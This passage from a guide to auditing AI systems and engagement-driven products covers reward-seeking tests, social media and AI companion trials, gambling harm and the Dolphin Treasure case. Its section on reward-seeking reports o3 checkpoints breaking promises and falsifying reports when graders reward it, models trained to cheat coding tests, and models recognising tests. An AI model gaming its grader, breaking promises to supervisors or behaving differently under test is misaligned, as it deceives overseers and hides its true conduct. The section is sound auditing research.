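Tests on the planted models can also mislead. Wang and colleagues re-examined 80 published ones and found that training had lowered their conversation scores to about 86% of the original model's on average. One common tool for reading a model's internal activity worked better on models that had kept more of their general abilities. A success rate measured on damaged models may therefore be a poor guide to the rate on a commercial product, and it could be too high or too low.

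Audits can also raise false alarms. In Taylor and colleagues' blind exercise, auditors classified only one of five models correctly and wrongly flagged all three harmless ones. Once they could train the models, they got two of five right. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) reports much better results: a person working with an auditing agent identified three saboteurs without flagging two harmless models. But those saboteurs had not been trained in concealment. A sensible audit would include a few models or versions that the auditor knows to be harmless, to measure how often its methods wrongly flag them.

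### Changing what a model believes about its grader

A model that does what its developer intends and a model that does whatever earns a high score behave alike as long as the grader rewards what the developer intends. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) separates the two with a divergence test in which the developer's intent and the grader's criteria conflict only in the model's beliefs. The paper calls a model *reward-seeking* to the extent that its behavior depends on what it believes the grader rewards.

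The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, could have stated the grader's preference in the prompt, but a capable model might have recognized the test. Instead they trained models on thousands of invented articles, memos and other documents. One copy of a model read that the grader rewarded one style of code and that users preferred the opposite. Another copy read the reverse. The measure of reward-seeking, which Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, call the *grader gap*, is

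rate of the style when the grader prefers it − rate of the style when the grader opposes it.

If the first copy used the style in 80% of its programs and the second in 30%, the gap would be 50 percentage points in the grader's favor.

The documents include an opposing party because in earlier trials they described only one party's preference, and models inferred that the others shared it. A model that adopted the grader's style in those trials might have been trying to please users.

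The main subjects were four versions of OpenAI's o3 model, saved at different stages of a reinforcement learning run without safety training. The researchers tested three harmless choices of coding style and set four parties against one another in pairs: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, EU law. This took 36 retrained copies of each version. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, the later versions sided more with the grader on average. Results changed comparatively little in conflicts that didn't involve the grader, so the models had not simply become more responsive to instructions in general.

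A further experiment replaced coding style with honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, then could complete its task only by breaking the promise. The documents said either that the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, or the reverse:

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty | Gap |
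|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version looks very honest in one column and very dishonest in the other. An ordinary honesty test would show only one of these results, depending on what the model assumed about its grader. The models showed a similar pattern in a task that tempted them to falsify reports.

They also tried the method on models with known aims. It correctly identified models that they had trained to please the grader or OpenAI's leadership. It did less well with a model trained to please users, which still slightly favoured the grader on three of four sets of tasks. They attribute this to weak training, which is plausible, since the model had moved in the right direction. Redwood Research had trained a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b to cheat on coding tests, and its average grader gap was 86 points, up from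 33 before that training. For a similar version of Kimi K2.5, the gap rose only from 2 to 15.

The evidence for a rise during training comes from one run of one model family, mostly on short programming tasks, and the versions tested were not the o3 that OpenAI released. The method also took a lot of adjustment. If an auditor used it on a new model and found no gap, they couldn't tell whether the model was free of reward-seeking or the documents had failed to change its beliefs.

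In the online discussion of *Measuring reward seeking via contrastive belief updates*, a reply suggests that the method could also measure sycophancy or secret loyalties. It could be extended to test whether a shopping assistant favours products that earn its operator more commission. An auditor could train one copy of the assistant to believe that the operator earns more from brand X, and another that it earns more from brand Y, while training each to believe that users prefer the other brand. If each copy recommended the brand with the higher commission, the auditor would have found a preference that swapping numbers in a database might miss. The company would have to let the auditor retrain copies of its model.

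### Limits of the behavioral evidence

A model may behave well only because it recognizes a test. In one of Højmark and colleagues' examples, a model decided to side with users because it thought graders would reward this. OpenAI uses the term *metagaming* for reasoning about feedback or oversight outside the scenario, which a model can do without concluding that it is in a test. An auditor can reduce the problem with realistic cases, by taking real users' queries, changing only the commissions and sending them through ordinary accounts. If the company shares its logs, the auditor can also look for divergent cases among real conversations. An assistant that favours commission over the user in 5% of test cases but 30% of comparable real ones has failed the audit, whatever the reason for the difference.

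The objective can also change after the audit, for example if the operator signs a contract with a different sponsor. Each repeat of the test should include some cases that the company has never seen and so can't have trained on. If the assistant favoured commission in 3 of 60 cases before an update and 15 of 60 after it, chance is a very unlikely explanation. Some systems learn continuously from users and have no fixed version, so the auditor has to test them on a schedule.

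Even a clear result doesn't establish what the operator intended. Suppose the assistant recommends the product with the higher commission in 41 of 60 divergent cases, but swapping the commissions changes only 3 of the recommendations. The assistant isn't responding to the commission figures, but it may have learned from its training text to favor famous brands, which happen to pay high commissions. Or managers may have tried several versions and released the one that earned the most, even though the model never had information about commissions. Users lose the same amount either way, but only the launch records can show whether the operator chose that outcome.

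## Measure what users gain or lose

Suppose a shopping assistant has failed a divergence test by steering people toward products that pay more commission. Its users may be losing $5 a year or $500, or nothing if those products cost more but last longer. To find out, the auditor has to compare how users fare with the assistant and how they would fare with some alternative. That means choosing the alternative, the outcome to measure, the period and the group of people to study.

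### The comparison and the outcome

| Compare the product with | To find out |
|---|---|
| No product | Whether people are better off using it at all |
| A neutral design of the same product | Whether a particular feature helps or hurts |
| A rival product | Whether people would do better elsewhere |

Researchers often have to give the comparison group something to do. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), one group chatted with the companion app Replika over three weeks while the other played word games, so having a daily task could not alone explain any difference between them. The four-week trial in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025) compared different ways of talking to a chatbot and different topics. That design can show which version of a chatbot is better for people, but not whether they would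 be better off without one.

For social products, the effect of one person leaving can differ from the effect of everyone leaving. Deseret News (2026) quotes the World Happiness Report on a sample of US college students, most of whom wished social media platforms did not exist but used them because others did. A student who quits alone may feel left out, so a trial of individual quitting could find no benefit even if all the students would be happier if the platform disappeared for everyone.

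Comparing countries usually gives weak evidence of a rule's effect. Germany bans losses disguised as wins in online slots. Auer and Griffiths found in *Differences in online gambling expenditure* that German players at the sites they studied lost a median of €15 in October 2025, about half the British figure. But Germany also limits slot stakes to €1 and caps most players' deposits at €1,000 a month, so nobody can tell how much of the difference comes from the ban.

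Money is the easiest outcome to measure, since the operator has the records, and time is nearly as easy. Health and dependence require questionnaires, such as the scales for loneliness, emotional dependence and problematic use in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025). The auditor can measure regret by asking people some days later whether they would make the same choice again.

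Gains measured immediately may not last. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, had undergraduates study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay with or without AI, then tested them unaided. Access to AI raised scores immediately. A week later, the gains remained for students who had used AI as a tutor but had faded for those who had let it write for them. The experiment randomized access to AI, not how students used it, so these two groups may have differed in other ways.

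### A small average gain that hides large losses

In an invented example, a betting app has 1,000 users. For each of them, the auditor somehow knows what the enjoyment is worth in a month:

| Per month | 950 light users | 50 heavy users | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of the enjoyment | £25 | £100 | £28.75 |
| Money lost | £5 | £400 | £24.75 |
| **Net gain** | **+£20** | **−£300** | **+£4** |

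The average user gains £4, and 95% of users gain £20. The other 5% lose £300 each and supply 81% of the app's revenue. An auditor who interviewed 20 random users would have a 36% chance of missing everyone who lost money.

Real gambling revenue is about as concentrated. Forrest and McHale (2024), in *The Dependence of Online Gambling Businesses on High-Spending Customers*, analyzed a year of records, to June 2019, from 139,152 British accounts at seven operators:

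| Accounts, ranked by total stakes | Share of operators' revenue |
|---|---|
| Top 1% | 37.4% |
| Top 5% | 66.9% |
| Top 20% | 89.2% |
| Bottom 50% | 0.5% |

Customers were ranked by stakes rather than losses because the biggest losers also pay for other customers' winnings, so their losses add up to more than 100% of net revenue. Everyone in the top 1% by stakes bet over £70,000 in the year, and their typical loss was a few thousand pounds. The median household's disposable income at the time was £29,400.

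Heavy spending and harm overlap only partly. The review *Gambling consumption and harm* describes a study in which 4.2% of gamblers accounted for half of all spending. Only 29% of these big spenders were problem gamblers, and 54% of the problem gamblers were not big spenders. An auditor who looked only at the biggest accounts would therefore miss more than half the people with a gambling problem and include some people who can afford what they spend.

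Account records also miss people who spread their gambling across several sites, but bank records can identify them. Among indebted people who had gambled in the past year, *Gambling among indebted individuals* found that the top 5% accounted for 53.9% of losses and the top 1% lost an average of €172,668 each. Because the sample was limited to people in debt, the figures are weak evidence about ordinary customers, but they indicate how large individual losses can get.

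The concentration of losses also varies by game. *Concentration of gambling spending by product type* (Rossow, Kesaite and colleagues, 2024) found that in Norwegian data for 2019, the mean loss was 1.4 times the median for one game and 17.5 times the median for another. An auditor should therefore ask for the median and top percentiles of losses for each product.

Even a regulator may not know how much the typical user loses. The Gambling Commission's *Median losses* (2025), a response to a July 2025 request, confirmed that the British regulator did not hold the median monthly loss per active user. Its published figures can be used to estimate an average. Online slots took £745 million in one quarter of 2025, when about 4.4 million accounts were active each month, which is roughly £56 per account per month. The typical player probably lost much less. In Auer and Griffiths's British data,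 across all online gambling, the mean monthly loss was €117 and the median €28.

### Why long sessions are weak evidence of benefit

Operators often cite usage as proof that people like a product. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares this to a party host who sees an empty bowl of potato chips and refills it. The guests may have loved the chips, or they may have been hoping that someone would move the bowl.

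Their model gives each user an impulsive side and a reflective side. On a video app, it works like this:

1. The reflective side wants to watch for a while, and after each video there is a chance q that it still wants more. On average it wants 1/(1 − q) videos.
2. Each wanted video is worth v. Watching any video costs W, the value of whatever else the user could have done with the time.
3. Each video has a chance p of hooking the impulsive side, in which case the user watches the next one without thinking. The researchers call p *moreishness*. Once the reflective side has had enough, the user watches another p/(1 − p) videos on average, which cost time and give nothing back.

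Adding up the two parts of the session gives

average session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

average net value = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p).

Let v be 2, W be 1 and q be 0.9, so that the user wants ten videos:

| Moreishness (p) | Wanted videos | Unwanted videos | Session length | Net value to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 1 | 11 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 10 | 4 | 14 | 6 |
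| 0.9 | 10 | 9 | 19 | 1 |
| 0.95 | 10 | 19 | 0 (the user stays away) | 0 |

As the videos become more moreish, sessions get longer and the user gets less out of them. In the last row, a visit would leave the user worse off, so the reflective side decides not to open the app. The company would see engagement rise steadily and then drop to zero.

Suppose the company had instead made its videos better, so that the user wanted 19 of them and left when satisfied. Sessions would again average 19 videos, but the net value would be 19 rather than 1. The company can't distinguish these cases by session length. The company in this model is trying to make users happy and has no interest in profit, but it has mistaken what they do for what they want. Good intentions are therefore not enough to show that an engagement target is good for users.

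Engagement can also be misleading when users aren't acting on impulse, if a product takes more of their time to deliver less value. Kleinberg and colleagues give the example of a long series of instructional videos where one short video would have been enough. An assistant that needs ten messages to answer a simple question would have the same effect.

More use means happier users if nothing on the platform is very moreish and everything is about equally valuable. To check whether these conditions hold, the auditor can survey people after sessions of different lengths. If satisfaction rises at first and then falls as sessions get longer, the content is probably both valuable and moreish. The auditor can also compare how long people wanted to stay with how long they stayed.

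The model assumes that the reflective side's wishes are what the person really wants. That is reasonable for someone who keeps resolving to watch less, but people also sometimes make dull plans and are glad they abandoned them.

### An audit of Twitter's ranking

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) tested this gap between use and preference on Twitter (now X). In February 2023, the researchers recruited 806 American users and collected two sets of tweets for each: the first ten that Twitter's ranking would have shown, and the ten most recent from accounts the user followed. The ranking predicted which tweets each user would engage with, for example by replying or lingering. Participants then rated all the tweets in random order.

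The effects below are in standard deviations (SD) of the ratings for the chronological feed:

| Outcome | Effect of the ranking |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed in political tweets | +0.75 |
| Hostility toward the other political side | +0.24 |
| Reader's own anger | +0.27 |
| Reader's own happiness | +0.12 |
| Reader's opinion of the other side | −0.17 |
| Wanting to see such tweets | +0.06 |
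| Wanting to see such political tweets | −0.18 |

Twitter's internal experiments had found that the ranking made people spend more time on the platform. But users barely preferred the tweets it selected overall, and they liked the political tweets it selected less than those in the chronological timeline. So for political tweets, spending more time on the platform was a poor sign of what people wanted.

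The researchers also re-sorted each person's tweets by how much the person wanted to see them. The resulting feed was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's. But almost all of the drop in hostility was in hostility toward the reader's own side, and the feed contained fewer tweets from the other side. People may enjoy such a feed more without becoming better informed about their opponents. A version that broke ties against hostile tweets avoided much of this problem. The test had only about twenty tweets per person to choose from.

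The participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general. The chronological feed was also not entirely neutral, because people tend to follow accounts the ranking has shown them. The audit did not measure lasting effects. Milli and colleagues cite experiments on Facebook and Instagram in which changing the ranking had no significant effect on political polarization up to three months later.

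### Trials in which people left social media

*The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest trial of leaving social media, which took place before the 2020 US election. The researchers recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users. They paid 27% of them $150 to stay off the platform for six weeks and the rest $25 to stay off for one week. Paying both groups to leave made it harder for participants to guess which result the researchers expected.

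Leaving Facebook for the full six weeks improved an index of happiness, depression and anxiety by 0.060 SD. If scores follow a bell curve, that moves a typical person from the 50th percentile to about the 52nd. Psychological interventions in a review the researchers cite had an average effect of 0.27 SD. The effect of leaving Instagram was 0.041 SD, and it was no longer statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for the many outcomes they tested.

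The Instagram group spent all the time they saved on other phone apps. The trial therefore compared using Instagram with using other apps, and spending that time offline could have quite a different effect.

A small average effect may again hide larger effects in some groups. Business Today (2026) reports an improvement of 0.111 SD for women aged 18 to 24 who left Instagram. The researchers had not planned this analysis in advance, so the result is unsettled, but it is a reason to run another trial on young women.

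Another analysis, described by PsyPost, pooled earlier trials of social media breaks and found no significant effect on positive mood, negative mood or life satisfaction. The two results are compatible, because a real but tiny benefit could easily go undetected in small trials. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.06 SD, a trial needs about 4,400 people in each of two equal groups, and the largest earlier trial was about a twentieth the size of Allcott and colleagues'. Either way, quitting for a few weeks does little for the average adult's mood.

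More dramatic results often come from weaker designs. In a study covered in ICT&Health's *One-week social media pause linked to better mental well-being*, people used social media normally for two weeks and cut back in the third, and their anxiety, depression and insomnia fell. The study compared them only with their own earlier weeks, so the improvement could reflect the break, the expectation that a "detox" would help, or anything else that changed that week. Most of the evidence also comes from the US and Western Europe, according to *Testing the causal impact of social media usage around the globe* (Rathje, Ašimović and colleagues, 2025), a plan for a global trial.

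### Trials of AI assistants and companions

Even an assistant that only helps with work may replace conversations with other people. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) paid 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either one day or 14 days. About 84% of them used ChatGPT mostly for productivity.

Loneliness fell by 0.10 SD more in the 14-day group, and the gap was 0.16 SD two weeks after the break ended. That group also saw more people in person and worked about as many hours as before. Some reported asking family or colleagues for help they would otherwise have sought from AI. The group's mood and general well-being did not change significantly.

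The design is good, but the result is fragile. The researchers had planned the trial to detect effects of 0.3 SD, three times what they found. About 26% of the one-day group dropped out before the final survey, compared with 14% of the 14-day group. The trial understates the benefit of stopping if the one-day dropouts were unusually lonely, and overstates it if they were unusually content. Everyone who took part was willing to give up AI for $40 a week, so the sample probably excludes the people who depend on it most.

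In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) compared companion-like AI with a neutral design. They adjusted one model's internal activity to make five versions, from cold and formal to very warm and eager for friendship. Each of 2,028 British adults then talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

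At first, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth conversation the gap had shrunk to 4 points. The difference in attachment grew over the month, with people who had warm versions feeling sadder when conversations ended. For every 23 people who got a warm version rather than a cold one, about one more came to want the AI more while liking it less.

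The warm versions slightly improved mood right after a conversation, but this effect shrank over time. After four weeks, they made no detectable difference to emotional health (0.00 SD, range −0.05 to 0.05) or social health (0.04 SD, range −0.02 to 0.10). The study is large enough to rule out a big average benefit or harm from warmth itself, at least at this dose. It can't rule out serious harm to a few vulnerable people, or effects from hours of daily use on a companion app.

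### Ask users to predict their own costs

None of these trials tests whether users know what a product costs them. A *comprehension test* does. For the Money Storm machine, where an hour at 40 cents a spin costs about $23 at the slower speed, it could run as follows:

1. Each player predicts their average loss for an hour of play.
2. The auditor gives a randomly chosen half a short explanation of how stake, speed and hold determine the cost. The other half read something unrelated of the same length.
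3. Everyone predicts again for a new case with the same true cost, such as 20 cents a spin at twice the speed. Players who have only memorized a number from the explanation may not recognize that it still applies.
4. Everyone then plays with their own money for as long as they like.

The results might look like this:

| Invented results | Explanation | Unrelated text |
|---|---|---|
| Median first prediction | $8 | $8 |
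| Median second prediction | $21 | $9 |
| Average time played afterward | 35 minutes | 50 minutes |

Players who were told the cost played 30% less than those who weren't. If both groups bet at the same rate, about 30% of the operator's takings from the uninformed group depended on their not knowing the cost.

The auditor should judge predictions against the calculated average, since the result of a single session is mostly luck. Averaging the predictions can hide players' errors. If half the players expect to lose nothing and half expect to lose $46, their average prediction of $23 matches the calculated loss even though every player is wrong.

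People are bad at estimating their gains and losses, even in hindsight. Forrest and McHale cite a study that asked 514 customers of an Australian betting site for their result over the previous 30 days. Only 4.1% came within 10% of the true figure. The same test works for time spent on a feed. Users can predict their minutes for the coming week, and their phones will record the actual total.

Understanding the odds doesn't always change behavior. *Gamblers Learn from Experience* (2020) reports that field experiments that told gamblers their chances of winning had mixed results. In the paper's data from Kenya, sports bettors were 2.8 percentage points more likely to bet after predicting an unusually high share of matches correctly, and 2.9 points less likely after an unusually low share. An explanation based on a player's own record might therefore work better than one based on general odds,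 and an auditor could test both.

### How the measurements go wrong

A short trial can make the worse system look better. A company that tested Kirk and colleagues' models for one day would have seen the warm versions' 11-point lead, but it would have missed seeing that lead shrink and users' attachment grow. The trial should last at least until the novelty wears off, and the auditor should check on users again after it ends.

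Without random assignment, the people who use a product most may already differ from everyone else. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) followed Character.AI users for about a year and found that sustained companionship predicted lower well-being. Companionship may have lowered people's well-being, or people whose lives were getting worse may have turned to it more. Only 439 of the 1,182 participants completed the second survey, and the study's statistical correction for this can't fully make up for the missing answers.

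Operators can also influence the result through their choice of metric. In the same quarter of 2025, the Gambling Commission reported 9% fewer online slots sessions of over an hour than a year earlier. But a couple of operators had changed how they measured session length, so some of the fall may have come from this change. A company that checks many outcomes can also publish only the flattering ones. If a product has no effect on 20 unrelated outcomes, there is a 64% chance that at least one will look statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

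The Facebook and Instagram trial had sensible protections against this. The researchers registered their outcomes before the final survey and adjusted for all 61 main outcomes. Meta, which owns both platforms, helped run the study, but the outside academics controlled the analysis and Meta could not block publication.

A good measure can stop working once the company has a reason to raise its score. Suppose 80 of an app's 100 users rate their well-being at 8 out of 10 and the other 20 rate it at 3, for an average of 7. If the app gets worse for the 20 unhappy users and they leave, the average rises to 8 although nobody feels better. Kleinberg and colleagues similarly point out that a company could reduce unwanted time to zero by driving everyone away. An auditor can guard against this by surveying people who have left and by keeping at least one measure that the company neither trains on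 nor sees in advance.

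## Choose a standard and write the verdict

An auditor who has measured how much users lose through a system still has to decide whether that loss is a failing, which depends on what the operator owed them. A salesperson who recommends the more expensive of two good laptops is doing an ordinary job, but an agent hired to find the cheaper one breaks a promise by making the same recommendation.

The auditor can choose among four standards. The invented ten-slot wheel, which plays a tune when it pays back 50 cents on a $1 spin, shows how they differ:

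| Standard | Question about the tune | Evidence the auditor needs |
|---|---|---|
| Deception | Does it lead players to believe something false? | What players believe |
| Unconscionable or abusive conduct | Does the operator take unfair advantage of players who can't protect themselves? | The players' weakness, and how the operator gains from it |
| Specific design ban | Does the wheel celebrate a payout no larger than the stake? | What the wheel does |
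| Duty to serve the user | Would someone acting for the player have chosen the tune? | What would serve the player best |

The duty to serve the user is the most demanding standard. Lawyers owe this duty to their clients, but casinos don't owe it to gamblers. A company can come close to accepting it through advertising, because people who are told that an assistant finds "the best product for you" may rely on the assistant as they would on an adviser.

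The auditor should choose the standard before seeing the results. Otherwise the client can fairly object that the auditor picked a standard because the product would fail it.

### The Dolphin Treasure case

Shonica Guy, an Australian who had gone bankrupt after years of playing slot machines, sued the casino operator Crown Melbourne and the manufacturer Aristocrat over a popular machine called Dolphin Treasure. According to Monash Lens' *Pokies addict loses case against Crown Melbourne*, she wanted fair design and clear information about players' chances. She did not ask for damages. In *Guy v Crown Melbourne Limited (No 2)* (2018), Justice Debra Mortimer of the Federal Court of Australia dismissed all her claims.

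The state regulator had approved the machine, which had five video reels. A random number generator picked a stop on each reel. In the main version, four reels had 30 stops and the fifth had 44, which gave 30⁴ × 44 = 35,640,000 possible outcomes. The player could not count the stops, because only a few symbols on either side of the chosen one moved across the screen.

The symbols were also unevenly spread. The symbol "10" appeared twice on the first reel, once on the second, six times on the third, twice on the fourth and four times on the fifth. Ignoring the wild card, five 10s could land on a given line in 2 × 1 × 6 × 2 × 4 = 96 ways, or once in 371,250 spins. If the fifteen 10s had been spread evenly, three to a reel, they could have landed in 243 ways, or about once in 147,000 spins.

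An information screen put the theoretical return to player at 87.97%. Guy's lawyers made five claims:

| Claim | Argument | Why it failed |
|---|---|---|
| Reel length | The even spinning and ticking suggested five equal reels | The display did not convey this |
| Symbol spread | The display suggested that each symbol was equally common on every reel | The display did not convey this |
| Return figure | The screen told players what share of their bets they would keep in a session | It did, but the confusion would not last |
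| Unconscionable conduct under case law | The companies exploited people vulnerable to addiction | No identified victim and no "special disadvantage" |
| Unconscionable conduct under statute | The same exploitation, as a system of conduct | Approved design, and no proof about an actual group of players |

Mortimer accepted most of Guy's facts about the reels and symbols. Aristocrat had deliberately imitated a mechanical machine, down to a sound its designers called a "reel clink". The reels were uneven, and nobody told players. But Guy's lawyers had no survey of players and no study of this machine or an equivalent one. None of the six former gamblers who gave evidence said they had formed any impression of the number of stops. Mortimer thought players watched for winning lines and did not think about how the reels were built.

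She also thought the difference in odds was too small to matter because no player would notice it. Her example was the top prize, where the chance was 1 in 41.5 million on some versions and would have been 1 in 27.6 million with a shorter fifth reel.

Her argument is weaker for ordinary symbols. Someone betting on 20 lines at 600 spins an hour would see five 10s about once in 31 hours on the actual machine and once in 12 hours on the one with even reels. A regular player might notice that difference. But Crown pointed out that a machine with even reels and the same prizes would return more than 100%, which no reasonable player would expect. Aristocrat would have had to cut the prizes to even out the reels.

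### A wrong figure that did not mislead

The claim about the return figure came closest to succeeding. The 87.97% is an average over all 35,640,000 outcomes, so it is a poor guide to what one person will get back in an evening. Mortimer found that the screen nevertheless conveyed to individual players that they could expect roughly that share of their bets back. Victoria's regulations referred to the return to "players", but the screen used the word "Player" and showed the figure next to others about the individual player's own chances. She rejected the companies' argument that the word "theoretical" would correct that impression.

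The statement was therefore incorrect, and Mortimer thought it likely to confuse. But Australian courts distinguish confusion from deception, and a false impression that quickly disappears is not enough to count as deception. She reasoned that anyone who started playing would soon see that the results were random, and that someone curious enough to open the information screen would probably also read the casino's brochures, which explained the figure. She called the wording undesirable, said a simple correction would fix it, and suggested that the regulator look at it.

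The judge's reasoning is right about the randomness but less convincing about the cost, which is hard to learn from a few volatile sessions. A player who reads 87.97% might also expect to lose about $2.40 out of $20, but an hour of 600 spins at 40 cents each costs about $29 on average. Nobody had asked players to predict their losses before and after playing, which would have tested her assumption directly.

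### Why the unconscionability claims failed

Guy's lawyers called losses disguised as wins the "crux" of this part of the case. Case law requires an identifiable victim whose disadvantage seriously affects their ability to judge their own interests. Guy gave no evidence that she had ever been to Crown's casino, and none of the others could show they had played any of the 38 machines in dispute.

Mortimer also preferred Aristocrat's experts, who said that even people with a gambling disorder make voluntary decisions about when and how to play. One of Guy's experts had copied passages from other people's work, including Wikipedia, and had changed some passages about other addictions so that they appeared to be about gambling. The judge disregarded everything that expert said.

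The statute does not require a named victim, but Mortimer still wanted proof that the companies had exploited an actual group of people at Crown. She found none, and noted that the stake and the win were always on the screen, so a player could see a net loss. An Aristocrat game designer testified that small returns are inevitable when people bet on many lines, and that too many of them can make a game less entertaining. Mortimer even thought the length of the jingle helped players gauge the size of a win.

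The designer's other reason was that the regulator had approved all these features under detailed rules that covered fairness. Yet she said that, to her knowledge, no regulator had ever raised the uneven reels as a concern. This should worry anyone who issues a narrow certificate, because people can cite an approval to defend a design feature that nobody examined closely.

Mortimer expressly left open whether such features contribute to gambling disorder, so the Federal Court of Australia did not find the machine harmless. She also refused to consider whether the uneven reels produced near misses, because Guy's lawyers raised this argument only at the end of the trial. An auditor who cites the case should say that the evidence did not prove these claims against these machines.

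The 2008 standard behind the approvals was meant to make machines fair, secure and auditable. The current version, in the Tasmanian Liquor and Gaming Commission's *Tasmanian Gaming Machine Standards* (2026), adds a goal of minimizing potential harm to players. If testers think the requirements don't adequately cover a new design, they must ask the regulator before certifying it. But machines already approved don't have to meet new requirements, so an old design can stay in use for years.

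### Britain's design bans

A British auditor could assess Dolphin Treasure's jingle without knowing what any player believed. Since October 2021, online slots in Britain may not use sounds or images that give the illusion of a win when the return is equal to or below the stake. The wording proposed for other casino games, as set out by the law firm Harris Hagan, compares the return with the *total* stake. The word "total" matters on a machine like Money Storm, where a winning line can pay twice the bet on it and the player still loses overall.

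To check the rule, an auditor bets on several lines, waits for a partial return and records what the game does. The ban also addresses Aristocrat's point about small returns, because even if they are inevitable, the game doesn't have to play music when it pays them.

The celebration ban was one of several changes. The regulator had decided that the industry's own code of conduct did not go far enough, according to CMS Law-Now's *Gambling Commission announces changes to strengthen the protections and controls* (2021). The Gambling Commission's *Updates to RTS effective 17 January 2025* lists the rules that now cover other online games:

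| | Online slots, from October 2021 | Other online games, from January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Celebrating a return at or below the stake | Banned | Banned |
| Autoplay and "turbo" features | Banned | Banned |
| Minimum time per game | 2.5 seconds | 5 seconds for casino games, except poker between players |
| Net spending and time played | Game must display them | Game must display them |

The speed limit for slots is fairly loose. It allows 1,440 spins an hour, more than most gamblers play, and the Gambling Commission acknowledges that many people were already playing more slowly than that.

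The Gambling Commission's *Assessment of Online Games Design changes* (2023) looked at what happened after the slot rules took effect. The share of sessions longer than an hour fell from 7.8% to 6.9%, according to the law firm Wiggin. Players did not raise their stakes to make up for the slower games, and fewer reported playing several games at once. The regulator found no significant loss of enjoyment. But players were no better at keeping to the time they had planned, and the regulator could not measure any effect on problem gambling.

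This is weak evidence that the rules reduced harm. The Gambling Commission points out that the pandemic was still affecting gambling and that some companies had changed their games early. Slots also became more popular, which could explain the fall in the share of long sessions. If 78 out of 1,000 sessions last over an hour and newcomers add 130 short ones, the share drops to 6.9% even though nobody has cut back. All the changes also came in together, so we can't tell from the results what the celebration ban did. Britain could have measured the ban's effect by introducing it on randomly chosen games first.

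The gambling industry was consulted on the 2025 extension. The Gambling Commission's *Summer 2023 consultation* (2024) counted 178 written responses, including 29 from people representing gambling businesses and two from trade associations. In the UK government's *Government response to consultation* on a separate proposal to limit slot stakes, respondents raised two common objections to tighter rules. They wanted to preserve consumer choice and warned that gamblers might move to illegal sites.

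The regulator's review of the 2021 rules found no evidence that players had moved to illegal sites, though people who use those sites may not say so in a survey. The objection about choice applies more strongly to a stake limit, which prevents a bet that someone wants to make, than to removing the jingle, since a player can still make the same bet without it.

A ban's main weakness is that designers can work around it. A game that pays 41 cents on a 40-cent stake is still allowed to celebrate the payout. The Gambling Commission reported no breaches of the slot rules by new games, but this design would not count as a breach.

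### Who may judge an objective

Auditors need some authority for calling an objective unacceptable. Ragnedda and Ruiu propose a "power test", under which every consequential AI audit would establish who defined the problem, who controls the system, who gains, who bears the errors, and who can contest a decision. Such an audit of the invented car lender would report that the lender chose to predict collections instead of repayment, that it profits from some failed loans, and that borrowers can't challenge a forecast they never see.

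Ragnedda and Ruiu would add these questions to existing assessments rather than create a new agency. They think the test is most justified for systems that affect jobs, credit, health, policing and similar matters, so a slot machine or a shopping assistant would not be a priority. Still, the questions take little effort to ask. They don't include a standard for judging the answers, however. If we learn that a sales director chose revenue as the launch metric, we know who is responsible, but we can't yet decide whether the choice was wrong.

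The objection that auditors should leave policy to others is similar to an argument Aristocrat made in the Dolphin Treasure case. Aristocrat told the court that Guy was asking a judge to add regulation that Parliament had not chosen.

Ragnedda and Ruiu answer that an objective is already a policy choice. That justifies reporting the objective, but not condemning it on the auditor's own authority. The auditor can instead borrow a standard from a law, a regulator's rule or the company's own promises. For example, anyone can check the finding "The assistant favors products that pay more commission, and the company advertises that it doesn't." If the auditor thinks a practice is wrong but no law, rule or promise forbids it, the auditor should label that judgment as an opinion in the report.

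A related charge is paternalism. Most people who gamble do so without harm, and many like the lights and music. Andrew Rhodes, chief executive of the Gambling Commission, wrote in its *New rules boosting safety and consumer choice* (2024) of balancing protection from harm against "respecting the freedom of adults".

The charge of paternalism is fair against an auditor who just dislikes gambling or treats every expensive choice as a mistake. It is much weaker against a finding that users would choose differently if they knew the cost, because that finding relies on the users' own preferences. The hardest cases involve people who understand the cost and keep playing anyway. The auditor can look at what these people do when calm, such as whether they set a spending limit in advance and later try to raise it. If they never try to limit themselves, the auditor has little basis for overruling them.

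### Who pays, and how to word a narrow pass

Companies often pay for their own audits, so an auditor who fails too many clients may run out of work. Ragnedda and Ruiu want regulators to approve auditors, set minimum methods and require disclosure of financial ties. They add that a provider should not be able to set the benchmark, pick the evidence and decide what counts as success without outside scrutiny.

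The contract can reduce the pressure on an auditor to please the client. The fee should be fixed and payable whatever the result, and the client should be able to correct facts but not change conclusions. The report should state the fee and what share of the auditor's income comes from the client. An auditor who gets 40% of its income from one company has a strong reason to keep it happy, even if everyone is honest. A regulator could also collect the fees and assign the auditors, so that a company can't choose a lenient one.

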